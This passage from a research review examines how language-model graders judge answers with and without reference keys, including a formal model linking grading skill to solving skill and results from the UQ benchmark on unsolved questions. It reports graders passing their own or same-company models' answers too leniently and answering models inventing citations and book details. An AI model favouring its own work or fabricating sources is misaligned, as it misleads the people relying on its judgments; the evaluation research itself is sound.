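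The questions a model gets wrong also tend to be harder, so the split does not prove that failing to solve a question causes bad grading. Two other results make difficulty alone a less likely explanation. With the expert's answer, GPT-4o graded responses to the questions it had gotten wrong nearly as well as the rest, so those responses were not hard to judge once the solution was known. The gap also remained among questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. On those questions, kappa without a reference across the five graders was 0.56 when the grader had also answered correctly and 0.22 when it had not. The next section gives a formal account of why grading accuracy would depend on solving the question.

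### Wrong, random and model-written references

On those same questions, the ones GPT-4o had got right, Krumdick and colleagues compared five conditions for all the graders together:

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and judged correct by people | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

The graders did much worse with a wrong reference than with none. The prompt told them that the reference was always correct, so they rejected many right responses that disagreed with it. They still passed few wrong responses, because these also disagreed with the reference unless they contained the same error.

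A random reference did little harm overall, probably because a grader can easily see that it belongs to another question. A reference with one altered step is more dangerous because it looks relevant. The faulty MT-Bench answers show that such references also occur by accident, and about 15% of the answers in SCRIT's key were also wrong.

The human annotators also had the expert's answer, with instructions to grade as if it were correct even if they noticed an error. A grader given the same answer might agree with them partly because both relied on it. This matters where the expert made a debatable choice. For example, one finance question asks for the ratio of a loan to the value of the property behind it. The expert's solution first subtracts part of the loan, which the lender has to keep, from the property value. A response that divided by the full value would get 33.3% instead of 34.5%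 and would count as wrong.

GPT-4o's verified answers suggest that this effect is small. The annotators had not used these answers as a guide, yet giving them to the judges raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.61, about two-thirds of the improvement from the experts' answers. The remaining difference of 0.08 is about as large as each figure's margin of error. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference has to be correct and that who wrote it matters much less.

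This could reduce the time it takes to make answer keys. Writing, cleaning and verifying each BFF-Bench question and its answer took about an hour. If a model drafted the answers, experts would only have to check them, although "No Free Labels" does not report how long checking alone takes. The saving would shrink as questions got harder. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so an expert would have had to replace about a third of its drafts. The method would save no time on unsolved questions, because nobody can easily confirm a draft answer to one.

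Model-written references carry a further risk, because graders tend to be lenient towards their own work. Every grader group in the study passed more wrong responses when the responses were its own, and the difference was especially large when it used its own answer as the reference or had no reference. Using the expert's answer as the reference reduced both the errors and this bias.

Checking the reference may matter less for open-ended tasks, where it is only one of many good answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, references from each of several leading models gave graders higher average accuracy than they had with no reference. However, a reference can mislead a grader on such tasks.

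### Graders that overrule the reference

Graders do not always follow the reference they are given. Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o a wrong reference that confused annuities, which pay a regular income, with a type of American retirement account. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was inaccurate and passed the correct response. The researchers saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this behaviour systematically with 13 graders and four sets of factual questions. They replaced each true reference with a false one and wrote one response to match each version. The graders' instructions were to judge the responses against the reference they were given, so a grader only had to notice whether the two matched. Some false references were plausible. Others were random answers of the same type, such as another person's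 name for a question about a person. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random replacements:

| Grader | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o failed mostly by rejecting responses that matched the false reference, accepting only 14% of them. One question in the study is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The false reference and the response both name the actor Bing Russell instead of the tiger Shere Khan. The grader rejects the response on the grounds that the reference is incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan.

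Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference cut its loss of accuracy on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, because the reasoning gave it more opportunity to use knowledge from its training. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss when the references were plausible but false.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models do not solve the problem. Their data support this for model size, but not for the newest models they tested. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, and the reasoning version of the larger Qwen model lost far less than the non-reasoning version. A smaller reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, still fell from 98.3% to 58.3% on SciQ. It usually accepted responses that matched the false reference, but also accepted most of the true answers that contradicted that reference.

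Lee and colleagues treat overruling as a failure because the grader's task is to apply the reference, which may contain information newer than the model's training data. If the aim is to find the truth, a grader should overrule a mistaken answer key. The danger is that it will overrule a correct one because its own answer is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that this was uncommon: given the expert's answer, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.83 on questions it had got wrong. Lee and colleagues likewise found less overruling where the models probably knew less, such as on obscure people and facts that change quickly.

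It can also happen with an ordinary reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question, "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", was ambiguous, and the grader accepted a response that answered a different reading of it than the reference did.

### VerifyBench: the same comparison on short answers

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, compared grading with and without references on a larger set. They paired each of 1,000 questions in maths, logic and general reasoning with one right and one wrong response, as marked by at least two people. The answers are numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options or short text. Twelve models judged the 2,000 responses one at a time, and guessing would score 50%.

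| Grader | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Eleven of the twelve judges did worse without the reference, by between 6 and 19 points. The exception was the smallest Llama model, which could not use a reference. Having a reference mattered more than size, since Qwen3-4B with one did much better than Qwen3-235B, a model almost 60 times larger, without one. Krumdick and colleagues likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the expert's answers did better than GPT-4o without them.

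VerifyBench leaves out proofs and open-ended questions, so grading with the reference mostly means deciding whether two short answers are equivalent. The graders' remaining mistakes were often failures to recognize equivalent answers, such as the right values in a different order or a correct expression left unsimplified. Without the reference, they had to work out whether the answer was right, which is a different task. Yan and colleagues did not separate the questions each grader could solve from those it could not, so their averages may hide the same split that Krumdick and colleagues found.

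Both studies also tested reward models, which are graders trained to score responses without a reference, usually from human preferences. On VerifyBench, the best one picked the right response in 78.0% of the pairs. On Krumdick and colleagues' pairs, the best of five reached a kappa of 0.44, lower than GPT-4o's without a reference on questions it could answer. So training a grader is not enough by itself to replace an answer key. A critic trained on contrastive critiques might do better, but neither study tested one.

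### Do newer models still need the reference?

The models in *No Free Labels* are old. Krumdick and colleagues revised the paper in April 2026 but kept the original graders, because every new model would have needed another round of expert marking. Today's models can answer many more of the questions, so they should grade those questions better. They may still have the same weakness on questions they cannot answer. Several studies with newer models test parts of this, but none separates the questions the grader got right from those it got wrong, as *No Free Labels* does.

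Han and colleagues' solar-cell experiment is the clearest evidence that current models still need an answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 graded far less accurately without one, though it could hardly have answered those questions from memory.

New models grade very accurately when they have a reference answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, judged another model's responses to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Given the verified answers, they averaged 96.5% accuracy. This figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the graders' own verdicts to decide most of the correct labels. They ran each grader with six combinations of prompt and reasoning effort, and where at least 90% of the 60 versions agreed, they took the majority verdict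 as the truth. This settled 553 of the 600 cases and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 90% on those cases. The study had no condition without a reference, so it does not show how many of the responses these models could have judged correctly without one.

Removing a reference may also change how strict a grader is. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded responses from AI agents that use software tools, and gave the same responses higher scores when they had no reference. The paper suggests that a grader with a reference may penalise harmless differences from it. The higher scores could therefore reflect missed errors, fairer grading or both.

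Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) observed a similar shift in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, in which models marked a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had also marked each script out of 35. Gemini Flash-Lite's marks were on average 1.78 points below the human marks with a reference solution and 3.30 points above them without it. Its typical error grew by only about 0.8 points, perhaps because it still had the mark scheme and marking guidelines. One older open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, improved by 3.12 points without the solution, because it had marked far too harshly with it. The researchers suggest it had relied too heavily on the reference. On a second exam, removing the solution made almost no difference to that model.

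*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found a link between solving problems and grading proofs, similar to the one in *No Free Labels*. When a grader had neither a reference solution nor a mark scheme, struggling to solve a problem made it worse at judging how much progress an incomplete proof had made.

Proof grading remains hard even with a reference, however. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models had both a reference solution and a mark scheme in one setting and neither in the other, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reference from that of the mark scheme. No model agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The researchers made the flawed solutions by planting errors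 in the reference solutions, so a grader with the reference could look for errors where the two texts differed. That shortcut would not work on solutions that take a different route from the reference.

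## The judge as a solver: a model of grading without a key

Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o graded far better on the questions it had answered correctly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a mathematical model that would explain this. They assume that a grader without a key works out its own answer and accepts any answer that matches it, which would limit how well it can grade to how well it can solve the questions.

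Chen and colleagues' practical concern is software that improves an AI agent by rewriting its instructions. The software tests each revision and keeps it only if the agent then scores higher on a set of questions, and scoring the answers requires a key. They wanted a way to tell whether a grader could replace the key before anyone relied on the grader.

### From acceptance rates to a formula

The measure of grading skill is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect grader has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

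Suppose a grader only accepts or rejects, and accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. It puts a pair in the correct order when it accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one, which has probability t(1 − f). It ties when it accepts both or rejects both. So

AUC = t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = ½(1 + t − f).

The grader in the earlier table of 100 answers accepted 75% of right answers and 12.5% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.81. Unlike precision, AUC does not depend on how many of the answers are right.

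Now let c be the grader's competence, the probability that its own answer is right, and let k be the number of possible answers. The model assumes that the grader reaches its answer independently of the one it is grading, and that when it is wrong, it is equally likely to have landed on any of the k − 1 wrong answers. It then accepts a right answer whenever its own is right, so t = c. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has made exactly the same mistake, so f = (1 − c)/(k − 1). Putting these into the formula gives

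AUC = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

With four options and a competence of 0.6, the grader accepts 60% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.73. At a competence of 0.25, it accepts 25% of both right and wrong answers, for an AUC of 0.5. If answers are free text, the number of possible answers, k, is practically unlimited and two independent mistakes almost never match, so the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, where c is the competence. A competence of 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.60.

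A grader can also do worse than chance. If it always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every right answer and accepts half the wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.25. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, use this reasoning to explain why their graders scored below chance on some hard reasoning problems. They also saw graders writing their own solutions to compare against. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution 39.1% of the time. Such mistakes can therefore explain many of its wrongful rejections, but not most of them.

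### When grader and answerer make the same mistake

Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly, because models tend to fall for the same ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a version with r, the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer because it has made the same mistake:

AUC = (1 + c − r)/2.

A grader beats chance only if c exceeds r. With c = 0.2 and r = 0.3, for example, it accepts 20% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.45. If mistakes coincide at least as often as they would if spread evenly, the earlier formula gives an upper limit on the AUC. The grader then needs a competence above 1/k to beat chance, but a competence above 1/k does not guarantee this. Random noise in the scores also pulls the AUC towards 0.5.

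*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If the 60% rate applied to the grader with a competence of 0.6, r would be 0.24 and its AUC would fall from 0.73 to 0.68. The competence needed to beat chance would rise from 0.25 to 0.375.

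The problem of shared errors is worst when a model grades its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a grading error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models and found that graders accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled the graders' own.

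A panel of graders helps less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders, so the panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent graders. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify mistakes the graders share. For unsolved questions, those examples would have to come from surrogates.

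### Skill at grading or a sense of difficulty

A grader can have a high AUC even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get 0. The AUC over all twenty answers is 0.9, although the scores depend only on the question.

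This can happen even if the grader doesn't score difficulty directly. Suppose the answers are free text, and both the answerer and the grader solve an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The grader's average competence is 0.5, which should give an AUC of 0.75. But the AUC over all the answers together is 0.91, because most of the right answers are to the easy question, which the grader usually solves.

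The remedy is to compare right and wrong answers only within the same question. A score based only on difficulty is then the same for every answer being compared, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a published method for predicting from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether its answer would be right. The method's AUC was 0.849 across questions but 0.496 within them. A measure of difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached 0.873 across questions on a set of 192,000 solutions.

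The within-question comparison needs at least one right and one wrong answer to each question, and a key to tell them apart, so it leaves out the questions that the answerer always gets wrong. Those are probably the most similar to unsolved questions.

### What Chen and colleagues measured

To test this model of grading, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet score answers that Claude Haiku, a smaller model, gave while the software was revising its instructions. The scores did not affect which revisions the software kept. Sonnet also answered the questions itself, which gave a separate measure of its competence.

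| Task | Possible answers | Competence | Upper limit on AUC | AUC, all answers | AUC within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 5 | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions | Free text | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 4 | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 | Not available |

In mathematics, Sonnet solved little more than the 20% expected from guessing, and its grading was no better than chance. On the factual questions, its AUC was above the limit over all answers but below it within questions. Haiku had answered each GPQA question only once, so there was nothing to compare within a question.

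Haiku also served as a grader, and the answers it graded came from a Haiku model. On the factual questions, its within-question AUC was 0.63, far below its limit of 0.82. If shared mistakes explain the whole shortfall, r was about 0.37, compared with 0.10 for Sonnet. Noisy scores could explain some of the shortfall.

On GPQA, Haiku broke the limit, with an AUC of 0.79 against a predicted maximum of 0.69. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences in difficulty inflated the figure, or that seeing a worked answer made Haiku more competent than it was alone. The second explanation would require a competence of 69% while grading, up from 54%. (The paper puts the requirement at 66%, but its own formula then gives only 0.77.)

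Four open-weight graders showed a similar pattern, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57 in mathematics and 0.67 to 0.80 on factual questions. Two of them solved 37% and 42% of the GPQA questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, but graded no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.48 and 0.47.

These results fit the model, but they are a weak test of it. Many outcomes are compatible with an upper limit, and the difficulty of the mathematics questions could by itself explain the low AUC on them.

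Competence is also easy to overstate. Sonnet scored 84.0% on GPQA when the researchers counted only the questions it finished answering, and 62.6% when they counted unfinished answers as failures. It scored 54.7% on similar but newer questions, which were less likely to be in its training data. Memorised answers help a grader on a familiar benchmark, as an answer key would, but not on an unsolved question.

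### Putting the grader in charge

Chen and colleagues then let graders decide which revisions to keep. A grader passed their screening test if its within-question AUC was reliably above 0.5. In the table, a false accept is a kept revision that made the agent worse, and a false reject is a discarded revision that would have improved it.

| Task | Who decided | Final score | False accepts | False rejects |
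|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer key | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| | Grader that passed | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| | Grader that failed | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| | Random choice | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Research mathematics | Answer key | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| | Grader that failed | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| | Random choice | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The grader that passed never accepted a harmful revision, but it rejected so many good ones that the agent did no better than with random choices. In mathematics, the grader that failed did worse than random. Because there were only three runs per method on the factual questions and two in mathematics, the kinds of error are more informative than the final scores.

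### Is checking easier than solving?

The model's main assumption is that a grader has to solve the question. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not always true, because a grader can sometimes check the units, a boundary case or a single step of a proof instead. They leave such cases out of the model. In the sequence problem from the first section, a grader can discredit the reasoning behind 1010 by trying a sequence that starts with 1 and 2, without finding 1347.

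The general formula, AUC = ½(1 + t − f), shows how much local checks could help. Suppose a grader cannot solve any of the questions and accepts every answer in which it finds no fault. If it finds faults in 40% of wrong answers and never in right ones, it accepts all the right answers (t = 1) and 60% of the wrong ones (f = 0.6), so its AUC is 0.70. A grader that relied on matching free-text answers would have to solve 40% of the questions to do as well.

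How much checking helps depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that it added most in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is quick to check even if it took a long time to fill in. Checking added less on questions of factual and specialist knowledge, where a grader needs much the same knowledge as the answerer. However, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that in experiments with invented facts, models did check better than they answered, though only at certain levels of exposure to the facts in training.

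*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared solving with checking on very hard mathematics by having three models check their own solutions step by step. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had solved correctly. A model that approved every step would have had equal shares, so their checking was better than approving everything. But where most steps were wrong, a model could also have beaten its solving score by rejecting every step.

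Local faults become harder to find as answerers improve. In experiments by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models more often contained contradictions or basic errors, while those from stronger models tended to follow consistently from an early mistake, such as a missed case.

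Training experiments also separate solving from judging. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models either to solve maths problems or to judge their own solutions, then tested them on judging another model's solutions. The smallest model scored 45.6% before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to judge. For the middle-sized model, learning to solve lowered the score from 59.8% to 55.2%, while learning to judge raised it to 65.7%. The largest model improved by about the same amount with either kind of training.

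Getting better at solving therefore does not automatically make a model a better grader, which is compatible with a formula that sets only an upper limit. But learning to judge also improved the models' solving about as much as direct practice did, and some of the improvement in judging may have come from that. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think it need not have, proving that a model can learn to recognise correct answers without becoming much more likely to produce them.

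### What critic training could improve

In this model, training a critic with an answer key could raise c, lower r or improve local checking. Raising c helps wherever the critic can learn to solve more questions. On a question it has no chance of solving, c is zero and matching free-text answers gives an AUC of 0.5 at best. If training raised c on an unsolved question, the critic could answer the question itself.

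Lowering r means learning not to fall for tempting mistakes, and a key helps by exposing mistakes the critic would otherwise share. But the benefit is limited. For the four-option grader with a competence of 0.6, removing every shared mistake would raise the AUC from 0.73 to 0.80. With c at zero, removing them would only bring a worse-than-chance grader up to chance.

Local checking is the skill most likely to carry over to unsolved questions, because the critic does not need to know the answer. Wu and Raghunathan provide some evidence for this from maths problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts. Their critic was a trained copy of the same model, so at the start of training it should have been almost unable to solve these problems itself. After up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision, Qwen3-8B solved 5.5% of them, up to twice as many as with an untrained critic. Across these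 and somewhat easier problems, the trained critic's precision was three to five times higher than the untrained critic's when both accepted the same share of solutions.

This is hard to explain if a critic can only compare answers with its own. But training may also have made the critic better at solving, and nearly 95% of the hardest problems remained unsolved.

Better checking cannot supply missing facts, such as the solar-cell median. Local checks are also better at rejecting answers than at confirming them. They can show that an answer is right only if it comes with an argument whose every step can be checked, such as a full proof. Critic training can therefore help more with an unproved conjecture than with an unsolved question whose answer is a bare number.

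The model does not cover open-ended tasks. *Competence, Not Accuracy* excludes them partly because there is no natural number of possible essays and graders use criteria instead of looking for a match. Having many acceptable answers can even make checking harder than answering. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that an answerer needs to find only one good answer, whereas a grader may have to decide borderline cases. For example, it is easy to produce two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two given networks have the same structure can be much harder.

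## UQ: graders checked on answered questions, then used on unsolved ones

If Chen and colleagues' model is right, a grader is useful on an unsolved question only when it can check an answer without solving the question. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested graders on surrogate questions with known answers, then used one grader to screen language models' answers to 500 unsolved questions. They then asked people who knew the subjects to check the answers that passed. The graders were general-purpose models following prompts, so the results are a baseline for a trained critic to beat.

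### Where the questions came from

The questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Nie and colleagues started with about 3 million unanswered questions and removed 99% of them with simple rules. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all and have attracted enough views and votes. Language models then discarded questions that looked vague, subjective or easy, and people made the final selection from the remaining 7,685.

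Of the 500 questions, 349 come from sites for mathematics or theoretical computer science. One of these is whether the plane can be split into two parts so that every disc of radius 1 lies half in each. Questions from the other sites include when the first overland road linked Sweden and Finland, and which science fiction story features an assassin released from a prison planet.

"Unsolved" here means that nobody had answered the question on the site where it was posted. Some questions may have been hard, and others may just have lacked a reader with enough time. While the researchers were preparing the paper, they solved one of the 500 questions and a Stack Exchange user solved another.

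### A grader in three stages

*UQ* calls its graders validators, because their main job is to rule out wrong answers and not to prove that an answer is right. The main one runs on OpenAI's o3 and has three stages:

1. **Fit.** The model works out from the answer what the question must have been, then compares this with the real question.
2. **Facts and logic.** It looks for factual mistakes, arithmetic slips and faulty reasoning.
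3. **Correctness.** It decides whether the answer is accurate and complete.

The model makes each of the three checks three times, and an answer moves on only if all three verdicts are favourable, so it needs nine favourable verdicts to pass. These verdicts are not independent, since in the published examples the model looks back at its earlier verdict and usually repeats it.

In one published example of the second stage working well, o3 claimed to prove that a certain quantity varies continuously. One step assumed that any bounded continuous function can be uniformly approximated by functions that equal zero outside a bounded region. The grader pointed out that this fails for the constant function 1, because every approximating function is zero somewhere and is off by 1 there. The grader could reject the proof without knowing whether the claim was true.

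The third stage rejected an answer by Gemini 2.5 Pro about the road to Finland. The answer described a plausible route around the northern end of the Gulf of Bothnia, but dated it only to the 17th or 18th century. The grader judged that date too vague for a question about timing.

### Results on the surrogate questions

As surrogates for unsolved questions, Nie and colleagues used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, leaving out multiple-choice ones. Five models answered 100 questions each, and the graders judged the answers without the key. The paper does not state how many answers were right, but the number can be worked out from the recall figures. A recall of 90.77% is 59 out of 65, and 98.46% is 64 out of 65, so 65 of the 500 answers were right, or 13%. Combining this with the published precision gives the counts in the table.

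| Grader | Answers passed | Right ones among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 445 | 59 | 13.3% | 90.8% | 21.6% |
| o3, plain prompt | 246 | 51 | 20.7% | 78.5% | 58.1% |
| o3, detailed prompt, majority of three | 156 | 42 | 26.9% | 64.6% | 72.6% |
| o3, three stages | 71 | 22 | 31.0% | 34.4% | 81.7% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must agree | 40 | 16 | 40.0% | 24.6% | 85.4% |
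| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 87.0% |

(The figures for o3's plain prompt and three-stage version fit totals of 499 and 496 answers, so a few verdicts seem to be missing.)

With a plain prompt, Claude passed nearly every answer. Of the answers it passed, 13.3% were right, compared with 13.0% of all the answers, so a pass was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

The best grader raised the share of right answers from 13% of all answers to 40% of those it accepted, but it rejected 49 of the 65 right ones. Its accuracy was 85.4%, far above Claude's 21.6% but below the 87% that a grader would score by rejecting every answer. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.23.

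A more useful measure here is how much a pass should raise our confidence in an answer. With b for the base rate, and t and f again for the shares of right and wrong answers that the grader passes,

precision / (1 − precision) = b / (1 − b) × t / f.

So a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. This ratio is 1.02 for Claude's plain prompt, 3.0 for the three-stage o3 grader and 4.5 for the strictest grader.

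Adding more checks did not reliably help. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of readings per stage from three to five, precision fell from 31.0% to 26.2% and recall from 34.4% to 25.4%, because the extra readings removed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The three-stage grader also has a lower AUC than a simple majority of three o3 verdicts, about 0.62 against 0.69. The three-stage grader reaches higher precision by passing far fewer answers, which makes sense if saving experts' time matters more than losing some right answers.

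### Results on the unsolved questions

Eight models then attempted the 500 unsolved questions. The three-stage o3 grader passed 193 of their answers, which covered 144 different questions. By September 2025, experts and some of the people who originally asked the questions had checked answers to 91 of those questions.

| Answering model | Passed | Checked | Confirmed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
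| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers accepted at least one answer for ten of the 91 questions (11%). Six of the ten were in mathematics. The last column adds up to 11 rather than ten, presumably because two models solved the same question. On the surrogates, 31% of the answers that the same grader passed were right.

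A lower base rate of right answers could by itself explain why the grader's precision was two-thirds lower on the unsolved questions than on the answered ones, so the two figures are hard to compare. With t/f still at 3.0, precision would fall to 11% if the share of right answers dropped from 13% on the answered questions to about 4% on the unsolved ones. A rate that low is plausible, because the unsolved questions were selected partly for being hard for models to answer. A question was kept only if language models rated GPT-4o's attempt at it as probably wrong, and for many sites the human reviewers also looked at answers from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when judging how hard a question was.

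But the grader's own rates must also have changed. On the surrogates, it passed 11% of the wrong answers and 14% of all answers. Four of the five models that wrote those answers also attempted the unsolved questions, where the grader passed only 5% of their answers. Even if all of these passes were mistakes, its false-pass rate had at least halved. It may have been stricter because many of the unsolved questions call for long proofs, which offer more places to find a fault. The rates measured on surrogates therefore did not carry over to the unsolved questions, and the pass rate is enough to show this without checking any answers.

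The reviewers also did not check a random sample. Nie and colleagues note that the sample leans towards wrong answers, since proving an answer wrong is easier than proving it right. The true figure could be anywhere from 7% (10 out of 144), if all 53 unchecked questions had only wrong answers, to 44%, if all 53 had a right one. To match the 31% from the surrogates, about 35 of the 53 would need to have a right answer. That seems unlikely, but the data do not rule it out.

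The mix of answering models changed too. Nearly half of the checked answers came from o3-pro, which had written none of the surrogate answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that graders miss more of the mistakes that strong models make, so o3-pro's wrong answers may have been harder to catch.

### What the reviewers counted as right

With only ten confirmed answers, a few debatable verdicts make a difference, and some of the published ones are debatable.

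One person asked for the title of a story they remembered, about a man who wakes from suspended animation to find that society has collapsed. The answer from o3-pro was Wilson Tucker's novel *The Year of the Quiet Sun*. A Stack Exchange user later gave the same title, citing the model's answer, and the asker accepted it. Yet *UQ* counts the model's answer as wrong because it included invented details about the book's length and publication.

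Two other answers amounted to "nobody knows". One question was whether a common method for solving logic puzzles is always fast on a certain class of easy ones. o3 replied that this was an open problem, and the reviewer marked the answer wrong because it settled nothing. The other question was whether a sequence of ever larger sets of numbers keeps growing forever. o3-pro also replied that the main question was open, but added that a famous unproved conjecture would settle it. The person who had asked was satisfied, and *UQ* lists the answer as a borderline success.

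Invented citations were a common reason for failure. In its answer to a logic question, o3-pro cited a paper by van Oosten and Pitts in the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society* for 1994. The grader had passed the answer nine times, but the reviewer looked up the volume, found no such paper and marked the answer wrong for that reason alone.

A grader can look up a reference without being able to solve the question, but *UQ*'s grader relied on a reasoning model and did not specialise in web search. A grader with a search tool should catch many nonexistent references. The tool would not help when a real paper does not support the claim, because noticing that takes some understanding.

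### Favouritism and unstable rankings

Krumdick and colleagues had found graders lenient towards their own answers. In *UQ*, graders also overrated answers from other models made by the same company. On the surrogates, Nie and colleagues compared the share of each model's answers that a grader passed with the share that were right. With simple prompts, Gemini was much more generous to its own answers than to others, OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers, and Claude overrated every model's.

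The three-stage o3 grader removed most of this bias on the surrogates, but it is less clear whether it did so on the unsolved questions. Reviewers confirmed 7 of the 85 answers they checked from OpenAI's models (8%) and 4 of the 21 from other companies' models (19%). One would expect such a gap if o3 still passed answers from OpenAI's models too easily. But the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the gap, and the reviewers did not choose at random which answers to check.

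Errors of this kind make it risky to rank models by how many of their answers a grader passes. Nie and colleagues ranked the answering models with six graders of different strength, and the order changed erratically. Four models came first under at least one grader. Only the strongest grader reproduced the true order, and without an answer key nobody could have known which grader to trust. On the unsolved questions, o3 had the second-highest number of answers passed, but reviewers confirmed more answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and from o4-mini than from o3.

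### Is there a gap between answering and grading?

Nie and colleagues built their graders on the idea that checking an answer to a hard question may be easier than finding one. They report that o3 correctly answered about 20% of the surrogate questions but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers, and that grading accuracy rose faster than answering accuracy as models improved.

These two percentages measure different things. Most of the answers were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored well above 65%, and a grader can raise its accuracy just by rejecting more. With a plain prompt, o3-mini passed 441 of the 500 answers and was 24% accurate, while o3 passed 246 and was 58% accurate. AUC rose less, from about 0.55 to 0.67. So o3 was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but much of its gain in accuracy came from rejecting more answers.

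There is better evidence that answering and grading are partly separate skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more of the surrogate questions correctly than o3, but o3 was the better grader.

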